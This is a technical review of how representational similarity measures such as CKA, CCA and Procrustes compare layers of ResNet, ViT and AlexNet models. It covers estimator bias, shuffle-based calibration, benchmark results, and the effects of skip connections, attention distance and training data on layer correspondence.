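With the costs above, matching A1 to B1 and A2 to B2 gives an average cost of (0.10 + 0.25)/2 = 0.175, while matching A1 to B2 and A2 to B1 gives (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. The method selects the first matching because its average cost is lower, and the result is the same whether the comparison starts from A or B.

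For networks of equal depth, the best plan always pairs layers one to one. For networks of different depth, some layers have to split their weight. AlexNet has 8 layers and ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so each AlexNet layer has a weight of 1/8, each block has a weight of 1/12, and every AlexNet layer corresponds to one and a half blocks. If the two networks developed similar representations at the same relative depth, the first AlexNet layer would match all of block 1 and half of block 2. The method does not force this order, so a diagonal pattern in P reflects a similarity between the networks.

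Soft matching of units is sensitive to rotation, which may be inappropriate for ViTs. Shah and Khosla therefore add a version that also fits a rotation R for each pair of layers. It alternates between finding the best unit matching for the current rotation and finding the best rotation for the current matching by Procrustes alignment. It updates the layer matching P with the resulting costs.

The fixed shares prevent one wide layer from being matched to all the others. The method's main weakness is that they also force every layer to have a counterpart, even when the other network has no similar layer. If AlexNet's fully connected layers resembled nothing in a ViT, P would still assign them to some of the ViT's blocks, and only their high costs or poor reconstruction scores would reveal the mismatch. The shares also depend on which layers the researcher lists. Counting every convolution in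 ResNet-50 instead of its 16 blocks would give each listed layer a smaller share and could change the correspondence.

Computing time also limits the matching of units between two layers, because it grows slightly faster than the cube of their width. Comparing ResNet-50's 16 blocks with ViT-B/16's 12 requires 192 matchings. Matching is feasible for layers with hundreds or a few thousand columns, but not for flattened tables with 100,000 or more. Shah and Khosla averaged over the patch tokens in their ViTs, so their correspondences between layers leave out spatial position.

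## Tests of the measures on cases with a known answer

Researchers test similarity measures on cases where they know the answer in advance, such as two copies of one network, networks deliberately trained differently, or unrelated tables of random numbers. They can't tell from a similarity map whether a measure works, because nobody knows the correct score for an AlexNet layer and a ViT block.

### Finding the same layer in a second copy

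In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of similarity measures that uses two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. For each layer of the first network, the test finds the layer of the second with the highest similarity score. The match is correct if both layers are in the same position. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and compared each network with the other nine. Each network has nine layers, excluding the output layer, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

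| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, wide bandwidth (0.8 of the median distance) | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, narrow bandwidth (0.2 of the median distance) | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

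The CCA family did little or no better than guessing, and changing the share of variance that SVCCA keeps did not help. This is probably because CCA tends to give wide layers higher similarity scores, whatever their position. For unrelated layers, the mean squared canonical correlation is about the width of the wider layer divided by the number of images. The flattened early layers of these networks have 32×32×16 = 16,384 units, while the last layer before the output has 64. With 16,384 units and the 50,000 training images, the mean squared correlation is about 0.33 even for unrelated layers.

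A second experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the family of networks that includes ViT, trained to translate English into German. All 12 sublayers had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 text tokens. This time, every measure was far more accurate than guessing (8%). For representations taken after the skip connection, accuracy was 95.2% with CCA (mean squared correlation) and 73.6% with linear CKA. ViT blocks are also equally wide, so CCA's failure on convolutional networks may not carry over to comparisons between two ViTs.

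A measure can pass this test even if all its scores are too high, because the test only checks whether it ranks layers correctly. The correct answer is also known only when both networks have the same architecture. When Kornblith and colleagues compared one of their small networks with a 14-layer ResNet, CKA was the only measure to produce a meaningful correspondence, but they had no independent answer to check it against.

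### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) judged similarity measures by whether they track differences in what representations can be used for. A measure is sensitive if its score changes when function changes, and specific if its score stays the same under changes that don't affect function. To measure function, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the representations and checked whether representations that a measure scored as less similar also differed more in probe accuracy. Some of the representations came from models trained with different random seeds, and others had principal components removed.

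CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions, so it can miss the removal of weak components, even though a probe may rely on them. Differences between seeds in weak, unimportant directions can lower the CCA score. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Procrustes did well overall in this analysis.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests in their ReSi benchmark. For images, they tested three ResNets (18, 34 and 101 layers), two ViTs (B/32 and L/32) and two versions of VGG, an older convolutional design without skip connections. They did not include AlexNet, whose closest relative in the set is VGG. They used two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the second of which contains 100 randomly selected ImageNet-1k classes.

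The table gives results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. Jaccard similarity compares an image's ten nearest neighbours in one network with its ten nearest in the other. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| What the measure should detect | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy between seeds | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
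| Differences in individual predictions between seeds | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Training on partly random labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a coloured dot that reveals the class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Amount of noise added to training images | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers in one network | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

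The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other three rows show how well a measure separates networks with the same kind of training from networks with different training, where 1 is perfect separation. All the tests except the last use only the final hidden layer.

No measure was best overall. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, did best for vision. The first two rows also show that all of these measures track differences in behaviour between seeds only weakly.

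The layer-order test is the most relevant to similarity maps. It assumes that similarity falls with distance inside a network:

m(Rᵢ, Rₗ) ≤ m(Rⱼ, Rₖ) whenever i ≤ j < k ≤ l

Here Rᵢ is the representation at layer i. Klabunde and colleagues used up to six late layers of each convolutional network and the CLS token after each ViT block, and counted how often the inequality held.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/32 |
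|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 93% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| RSA | 95% | 97% | 91% | 100% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 85% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PWCCA | 82% | 95% | 83% | 100% |
| SVCCA | 72% | 72% | 69% | 86% |

On ImageNet-100, CKA and RSA were the most reliable of these measures for ResNets. Nearly all of the measures pass for ViTs, so the ViT results are little help in choosing between them. The results also depend on the dataset, and CKA's rate for ResNet-18 fell to 65% on CIFAR-100. Other researchers have required measures to separate families of architectures, but ReSi tests one architecture at a time, so a good result does not guarantee that a measure compares a ResNet with a ViT correctly.

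### Why ordinary CKA finds similarity in noise

ReSi compares scores with one another, which leaves open whether a CKA of 0.6 is high in itself. The answer depends on how much of the score is the small-sample inflation of ordinary CKA. Suppose that X and Y are independent tables of normally distributed noise with n images, p units each and a variance of 1. After centring, the expected score follows in three steps:

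1. Each entry of XᵀY adds up products of unrelated numbers. Its average is 0, but its average square is n − 1. There are p² entries, so the expected value of ‖XᵀY‖² is p²(n − 1).
2. In XᵀX, the p diagonal entries have an average square of (n − 1)(n + 1), and the p(p − 1) other entries have an average square of n − 1. The expected value of ‖XᵀX‖² is therefore p(n − 1)(n + p), and the same holds for YᵀY.
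3. CKA divides ‖XᵀY‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, which gives approximately

CKA ≈ p²(n − 1) / [p(n − 1)(n + p)] = p/(n + p)

Two unrelated layers as wide as the flattened last stage of ResNet-50 (100,352 units) score about 0.99 when compared on 1,000 images. Unrelated layers as wide as the averaged version of that stage (2,048 units) score 0.04 when compared on 50,000 images.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for layers of different widths p₁ and p₂, which can be written as

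CKA ≈ √[ p₁/(n + p₁ + 1) × p₂/(n + p₂ + 1) ]

For noise tables with the dimensions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 layers, it gives the following scores:

| Layers (units) | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet stage 1, averaged (256), and ViT block, averaged (768) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ResNet stage 4, averaged (2,048), and ViT block, averaged (768) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
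| ResNet stage 4, flattened (100,352), and ViT block, flattened (151,296) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

With 1,000 images, the chance score rises from 0.30 at the first ResNet stage to 0.54 at the last, only because the last stage has more channels. A similarity map could therefore suggest that ViT blocks resemble late ResNet layers more than early ones when they resemble neither. The effect is weaker for real layers than for noise.

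Subtracting the chance score does not solve the problem, because width also inflates the scores of layers that do share something. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for two noisy layers with a common signal. If the signal makes up half of each layer's variance, the true CKA is 0.25, but for a fixed number of images, the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider. This happens because in very wide noisy layers, each image's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other images. The image-by-image tables of dot products for any two such layers look alike because both have large values on the diagonal.

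### The unbiased estimator

The correction removes these diagonal values. Let K and L be the image-by-image tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The unbiased estimator, which Le Song and colleagues derived, replaces CKA's numerator with

H(K, L) = 1/[n(n − 3)] × [ tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(n − 2) ]

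The first term, tr(KL), multiplies the two networks' similarities for each pair of different images and adds up the results. The other terms centre the tables without bringing the diagonal back. The corrected score is

CKA = H(K, L) / √[H(K, K) H(L, L)]

Debiased CKA, as Murphy and colleagues call it, can be slightly negative, unlike ordinary CKA. It is a ratio of unbiased estimates, so it is not exactly unbiased itself.

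They compared a random table of 1,024 images and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. The ordinary score rose steadily with the number of units, from about 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula above, while the debiased score stayed near 0.

Another test compared two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. As a control, the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. For functional MRI, which measures blood flow, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the unshuffled recordings than for the shuffled ones. For magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields, it was the same for both. Debiased CKA was about 0 for all shuffled data, and positive only for some of the unshuffled MRI data.

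Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly reflects the general structure of brain data. Dimensionality alone may explain the scores for shuffled images, since shuffling does not change a table's width or the spread of its variance. They did not recalculate other researchers' scores, but they note that several earlier papers comparing networks and brains with CKA do not specify whether they used the debiased version.

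### Calibration against shuffled images

Shuffling also provides a baseline for measures that have no formula for their bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a general procedure:

1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, recalculate the score, and repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, which unrelated layers exceed at most 5% of the time.
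4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

calibrated score = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

In the four-image example used to compare the measures, layers X and Z had a CKA of 0.78. Over all 24 possible orders of Z's images, the average CKA is 0.52, and a third of the orders give 0.78. With so few images, a CKA of 0.78 is no evidence that the layers are related.

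Selecting the best match from a map creates another bias, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Calibrating each cell separately is not enough to correct this. Instead, the same shuffle can be applied to every layer of one network, with the highest score in the whole map recorded for each shuffle and these maxima used as the baseline. The bias grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, M. The paper's upper bound on it is proportional to √(log M), so going from the 96 pairs of AlexNet and ViT-B/16 to the 192 pairs of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 raises the bound by only about 7%. For these networks, differences in width are probably the greater problem.

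Calibration weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable. The 2026 paper repeated their comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

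The chance level of that neighbour measure is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 here, whatever the width. This is a good reason to use a neighbour measure alongside CKA, and the results for Jaccard similarity in ReSi also support this. But the experiment compared images with text, so it does not show that published similarities between ResNets and ViTs are inflated by the same amount.

### Reading a map of ResNet and ViT

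Suppose a map shows an ordinary CKA of 0.6 between the averaged last stage of ResNet-50 and an averaged ViT-B/16 block. With 1,000 images, the noise score would be 0.54 and the calibrated score about 0.13. With 50,000 images, the noise score would be 0.02 and the calibrated score about 0.59. The noise formula overstates the correction for real layers, but readers still need the number of images and the width after pooling to tell which case is closer. They also need to know whether the map uses the ordinary or the unbiased estimator.

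Scoring above a shuffled baseline only shows that two layers are related. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, and a full shuffle breaks up these groups, so two layers can score above the baseline just by sorting images into the same classes. Shuffling only within classes would test whether the layers also represent differences within a class similarly, such as those between two beagles, but the untrained baseline would still be needed.

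## ResNet and ViT layers compared by centered kernel alignment

Most later comparisons of ResNet and ViT layers start from a 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues. They drew CKA maps of several ViTs and ResNets, then ran experiments to explain the differences. Most of their networks were trained on JFT-300M, so the results do not necessarily apply to networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

### Networks, estimator and images

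The study covers ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 with twice the usual number of channels, and four ViTs: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. B, L and H stand for Base (12 blocks), Large (24) and Huge (32), and the number is the patch width in pixels.

Raghu and colleagues used the unbiased estimator H, but applied it to small batches of images so that the image-by-image tables would fit in memory. For each batch b, with tables K_b and L_b for the two layers, they calculated H, and then combined the batches:

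CKA = mean H(K_b, L_b) / √[mean H(K_b, K_b) × mean H(L_b, L_b)]

Each score was computed from 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, and the results were averaged over 20 repetitions. The ordinary estimator would badly inflate the scores with batches of this size. With the unbiased estimator, reducing the batches to as few as 128 images had no noticeable effect on the results.

The maps use held-out images from JFT-300M, while most of the other experiments use the ImageNet-1k validation set. The choice of test images made no meaningful difference, so the training data is the main obstacle to applying the results to ImageNet-1k.

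### Maps within and between networks

The maps include normalisation steps and other intermediate layers, which gives ResNet-50 more than 120 layers and ViT-L/16 more than 140. In the maps that compare a network with itself, the ViTs have high scores almost everywhere, even between their lowest and highest layers. The ResNets have distinct stages, with much lower scores between early and late layers.

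A ViT's CKA similarity map is uniform only by comparison with a ResNet's. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) compared supervised transformers with transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The layers of the transformers trained to fill in images were almost identical under CKA, while a supervised model trained from scratch had different representations in different layers.

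The maps between the two architectures show which layers correspond. The fractions for the first pair are approximate and do not quite add up to the whole ViT.

| Networks | ResNet layers | Most similar ViT layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 or ViT-H/14 | Lower half | Lowest quarter |
| | Upper half | Next third |
| | No close match | Last third |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 | Lowest 60 of just over 120 | Lowest 25 of just over 70 |
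| ResNet-152 and ViT-H/14 | Lowest 100 of about 350 | Lowest 30 of about 190 |

In all these pairs, ViT reaches a similar representation at roughly 50–70% of the ResNet's relative depth. The first eight of ResNet-50's 16 blocks resemble about the first six of ViT-L/16's 24, and the other eight resemble about the next eight. The last eight or so ViT blocks have no close counterpart. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which compares models by visual concepts instead of CKA, found a similar offset between the early layers of ResNet-50 and a small ViT.

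Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that CKA reduces each comparison to a single number. A measure based on nearest neighbours could rank the layers differently.

### Attention distance

One possible reason for the offset is that a ViT can combine distant parts of an image in its first block, while a ResNet has to build up its receptive field gradually. Raghu and colleagues tested this using attention distance, a measure that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had introduced with ViT. For one attention head and one image, it is

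d = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

Here N is the number of patches, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from patch i to patch j, and pᵢ is the position of patch i in pixels. A head in which each patch attends only to itself has a distance of 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 224-pixel image has a distance of just under 120 pixels.

In ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, the first two blocks had both local and global attention heads, while all heads in the last two blocks were global, based on attention distances averaged over 5,000 images. Both models were pretrained on JFT-300M and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

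To test whether global attention produces different features, Raghu and colleagues divided the attention heads of the first ViT block into subsets, from the most local to the most global, and compared each subset's output with the first five blocks of a ResNet. In ViT-L/16, similarity fell steadily as attention distance rose from about 40 to 100 pixels, and all the plotted scores were between about 0.25 and 0.6. ViT-H/14 showed the same trend.

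The local heads in a ViT's first block therefore compute features more like those of an early ResNet layer than the global heads do. But the experiment only varied which heads were compared, without retraining a ViT with restricted attention, so it can't separate the effect of attention distance from other differences between the heads.

Attention distance is also a crude measure of how much of an image a head combines. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that it can be high because different patches attend to different distant areas, in which case the head does not necessarily combine information from the whole image.

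Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields by calculating the gradient of a layer's central position with respect to every input pixel, which shows how strongly each pixel affects that position. In ResNet-50, the receptive field grew gradually with depth. In ViT-B/32, it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network. Even then, a ViT token depended strongly on its own patch. This dependence was much weaker in the attention output before the skip connection added the token's previous value, which suggests that skip connections preserve local information.

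### Skip connections

Both architectures have skip connections, but they may carry different shares of the signal. Raghu and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = ‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

where z is the representation that the skip connection carries forward and f(z) is what the attention step or the small two-layer network adds to it. If r is 10, the addition is a tenth as large as the original. The ratios were much higher in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet than in a ResNet-50, so each step in the ViT changed the representation less.

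In the first half of the ViT, the skip connections carried the CLS token forward almost unchanged, while the blocks made larger changes to the patch tokens. This reversed in the second half, where the blocks changed the CLS token substantially and left the patch tokens mostly as they were.

The ratios alone do not prove that skip connections make a ViT's map uniform, so Raghu and colleagues trained several new ViTs, each without skip connections in one block. They published maps for the models altered at block 1, block 7 and block 10. In each map, layers on the same side of the altered block remained similar to one another but had very little similarity to layers on the other side. Removing the skip connections from a middle block also lowered performance by 4%.

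A block without skip connections cannot pass its input along unchanged, so it has to recompute everything later blocks use. The split is good evidence that copying through skip connections produces much of the similarity between a ViT's early and late layers. It is weaker evidence about why ViT differs from ResNet, because the experiment did not remove or strengthen a ResNet's skip connections.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), which studies a ViT trained on ImageNet-1k, warns that high similarity between layers may partly reflect these connections, and that two layers with a high CKA can still encode different features.

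### CLS token or average pooling

To test how much the choice of readout matters, Raghu and colleagues trained a version of ViT-B/32 with no CLS token. This version averages the tokens of the last block, as a ResNet averages its positions, and classifies the image from that average. The only other change to the training settings was a lower initial learning rate.

They then calculated the CKA between single tokens from the last block and each patch of the input image. In the standard ViT, a token from the interior of the image was most similar to the patch at its own position, and a token from the edge was similar to several edge patches. In ResNet-50, a single position in the last layer was about equally similar to patches across a broad area. The ViT with average pooling also localised much less precisely than the standard one. Some of the spatial difference between late ViT and ResNet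 layers therefore comes from how the network is read out rather than from attention itself.

Another test used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on ten images per ImageNet class. Probes given a single patch token from the last block of the standard ViT had an accuracy of about 10% or less. Accuracy was about 57% for a single token from the ViT with average pooling and 44–52% for a single position in ResNet-50. Average pooling makes every token contribute directly to the prediction, so training favors class information in each one, whereas a standard ViT needs it only in the CLS token. When the probes used each ViT's own readout (the CLS token or the pooled average), the two versions performed about equally well, so similar accuracy does not require similar patch tokens.

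These results may help explain why the last third of a ViT has no close match in a ResNet. Raghu and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly change the CLS token. But in a flattened table, the CLS token of ViT-L/16 is only one of 197 tokens, so changing it would have little effect on the score unless its values were unusually large. Localisation may be at least as important, since late patch tokens still represent their own part of the image, while late ResNet positions represent a much larger area.

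*Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a similarity measure that ignores differences in position. It rearranges the positions of one image to match those of another as well as possible, then measures how similar the two images are. Late ViT and ResNet layers might look more alike under such a measure. A CKA map comparing a ResNet with the average-pooled ViT would also help, because the cross-architecture maps in the 2021 study use ViTs with a CLS token.

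### Which results apply to ImageNet-1k

The table sorts the results of Raghu and colleagues by training data. Where they name no other dataset, it lists their default, JFT-300M.

| Result | Networks | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity maps within and between architectures | ViTs and ResNets | JFT-300M |
| Local and global heads in the first blocks | ViT-L/16, ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M, then ImageNet-1k |
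| No local heads in the first blocks | ViT-L/16, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k only |
| Some local heads in the first blocks | ViT-B/32 | JFT-300M; also ImageNet-1k only |
| Local heads more similar to early ResNet layers | ViT-L/16, ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M (default) |
| Skip connections carry more in ViT than in ResNet | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k |
| Map splits without skip connections in one block | ViT | JFT-300M (default) |
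| Average pooling reduces localisation | ViT-B/32 | JFT-300M (default) |

Results from an ImageNet-trained ViT therefore directly support the finding about the strength of skip connections, but not the correspondence between ViT and ResNet layers.

Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 on 3%, 10% and 30% of JFT-300M, then compared each block with the same block of a model trained on the full dataset. The lower blocks were very similar even with 3% of the data, while the higher blocks needed more data to become similar, especially in ViT-L/16. This gives some reason to expect the early part of the map to hold for models trained on ImageNet-1k, but less reason to expect the late part to. However, 3% of JFT-300M is still about 9 million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet-1k.

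When ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 were trained only on ImageNet-1k, even the attention heads in their earliest layers attended over long distances. Both models performed much worse than their JFT-trained versions, and Raghu and colleagues suggest that early local information is important for good performance. ViT-B/32 did learn some local attention from ImageNet-1k, and it performed about as well as its JFT-trained version. The lack of local heads therefore seems to depend on the model's size relative to its training data, so a result for ViT-L/16 may not hold for ViT-B/16.

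Other work on ImageNet-trained ViTs supports this. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reports that training ordinary ViTs with the DeiT recipe encourages local attention. It also introduces a ViT whose first ten blocks start with attention patterns that imitate convolutions. Each head in these blocks has a learned gate that sets how much its attention depends on position and how much on content, so training can move it away from this starting point. This ViT was more accurate on ImageNet than DeiT, especially when training images were scarce. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) trained a Base-sized ViT on ImageNet with one token per pixel. The model's early layers focused on small groups of pixels, even though the design had no patches to encourage this.

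The training recipe may matter as much as the number of training images. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT with every combination of three techniques. AutoAugment distorts the shapes and colours of training images, label smoothing makes the target labels less absolute, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The table shows six of the eight combinations for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Distances are fractions of the image grid's diagonal, and evenly spread attention would have a distance of about 0.42.

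| Techniques | Distance of the most local head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 48.5% |
| Label smoothing | 0.315 | 49.2% |
| AutoAugment | 0.254 | 55.2% |
| CutMix | 0.021 | 55.1% |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 0.210 | 55.6% |
| All three | 0.008 | 63.4% |

Every combination that included CutMix produced at least one extremely local attention head, with a distance of 0.024 or less. Santiago Toledo and Martínez explain that CutMix forces the network to recognise objects from parts of an image, which makes it useful for early layers to extract local detail. They conclude that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, though it reduced the smallest distance from 0.316 to 0.254. AutoAugment alone and CutMix alone gave almost the same accuracy but very different attention, so better classification does not by itself explain local attention.

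These results come from one random seed and a network with only 2.4 million parameters. The effect was also much weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. There, all three techniques together, with a simpler colour distortion in place of AutoAugment, reduced the smallest distance from 0.301 to 0.244.

Still, DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, and torchvision trained its ViT-B/16 with a modified version of that recipe. Its early blocks might therefore have more local heads than those of the ImageNet-only ViTs in the 2021 study. If local heads make a ViT block more like an early ResNet layer, these blocks should also have a higher CKA with ResNet-50. This is a prediction, because Santiago Toledo and Martínez measured attention but did not compare their ViT with a ResNet.

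The correspondence between layers changes when the models are trained on much less data. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) drew CKA maps of ViTs and ResNets trained on small datasets and found patterns very different from those for JFT-300M. ImageNet-1k is between those small datasets and JFT-300M in size. A direct test would compare ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16, both trained only on ImageNet-1k, using the unbiased estimator and several seeds.

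### Summaries that reverse the finding

In the 2021 study, the lower half of ResNet-50 has a clear counterpart in the lowest quarter of ViT, while the last third of ViT is unlike any part of the ResNet. Some later papers reverse this result. For example, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, reports that the study found "divergence in early layers but convergence in later ones".

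The first half of the survey's description has some basis. Raghu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers of ResNet and ViT compute their representations differently, because ViT needs fewer layers and uses more global information. The networks still arrive at similar representations, so this conclusion is compatible with high CKA scores between early layers at different relative depths. The second half of the description has no basis in the study, which describes the highest ViT layers as quite different from those of ResNet.

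In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) correctly describe ViT's maps as uniform and ResNet's as more hierarchical. But they also state that supervised networks of different architectures have different early features and closely aligned final representations on ImageNet. They cite a 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues, which predates ViT and so cannot support the claim for ResNet and ViT.

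Other CKA comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers also find the most similarity in early layers. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *One-for-All*, compared a small ViT with MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, and found that MobileNetV2's features resembled only those of the shallower ViT layers. *Distilling Knowledge from Heterogeneous Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) examined networks that label every pixel of an image and found similar features only in shallow layers. Neither result is a replication for ImageNet-1k, because the 2025 paper concerns a different task and Hao and colleagues do not identify in their main text the training data of the networks in their maps. Hao and colleagues also give the formula for the ordinary CKA estimator, not the unbiased one.

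The distinction matters for knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Two accurate classifiers necessarily agree on many class scores, but their late hidden layers can still arrange the images differently. Hao and colleagues concluded from their maps that copying features directly across architectures was unreasonable, since the late layers of a ResNet and a ViT do not converge. They instead attached extra classifiers to the small network's intermediate layers and trained these to match the large network's final class scores, which improved the small networks' accuracy by up to 0.7% on ImageNet-1k.

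## Depth, random seeds and training time

Two ResNet-50s trained on the same images from different seeds learn similar but not identical layers, and the similarity between them helps to interpret scores between architectures. Suppose a ResNet-50 layer scores 0.55 against a ViT block. If that layer scores only 0.6 against the same layer of a second ResNet-50, architecture accounts for little of the difference, but if it scores 0.95, architecture matters a great deal. The untrained baseline is the bottom of the scale and the score between seeds is roughly the top, and both change with depth.

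### Four copies of AlexNet

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which compared four AlexNet-type networks trained on ImageNet-1k from different seeds. Their accuracies were almost equal, from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each convolutional layer, Li and colleagues recorded every channel's values over the validation images and correlated one network's channels with those in the same layer of another.

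A second experiment predicted each channel of one network as a weighted sum of another network's channels. A penalty on the weights forced the prediction to rely on only a few channels.

| Layer | Channels with no partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.496 |
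| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.477 |

Most channels in the first layer had a partner, but very few in the fourth did. The proportion rose again in the fifth. In every layer, some channels had a nearly perfect partner while others had none, which suggests that the networks share some core features and that each also learns rarer ones.

A channel without a partner may still carry information that the other network has. Li and colleagues give the example of one network using six filters to represent faces and another using five, which leaves one filter unmatched. The second experiment supports this for the early layers. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels from one network was enough to predict each channel in the other with an error of 0.235, and in the second layer about 2.5 were enough.

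The predictions for layers 3 to 5 were poor, which may be partly due to the fitting procedure. In layer 5, the error was slightly higher with no penalty than with the heaviest one, even though a fit with no penalty could have used the same weights. The procedure had therefore probably not found the best weights when it stopped after 4,500 steps, which Li and colleagues also considered possible. Their results therefore do not show that the higher layers of AlexNet differ in content.

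*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), a theoretical study, found that the convolutional layers of separately trained copies of a network were less similar than researchers commonly expected. It could not determine whether the networks really differed or the similarity measure was unsuitable. The earlier *Convergent Learning* left the same question open.

### Before and after the activation function

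Measured similarity depends partly on where in a layer the networks are compared. AlexNet follows each convolution with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) compared AlexNet-style networks from different seeds just before and just after the activation function. The comparison used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and added noise to imitate neurons.

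Before the activation function, the networks' responses were nearly linearly related at every layer. After it, linear regression predicted one network's responses from the other's only moderately well, especially in the middle layers. The next layer's weighted sums restored the nearly linear relationship, and its activation function weakened it again. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern zippering.

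The four-image example used to compare the measures shows how it can arise. Layer Y is layer X rotated by 45 degrees, so each predicts the other perfectly. ReLU changes them as follows:

| Image | X after ReLU | Y after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, √2) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In X, the sum A + D still equals B + C. Any linear map, with or without an added constant, preserves this equality. In Y the two sums are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), so no linear map can turn X into Y any more. The best linear map from X to Y explains 67% of the variance in Y, and the best one from Y to X explains 75% of the variance in X.

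Thobani and colleagues tested whether the activation function was responsible for differences between their networks. They undid softplus in one network, applied a linear map and then reapplied softplus. This predicted the other network much better than ordinary regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so little of the remaining difference seems to be predictable.

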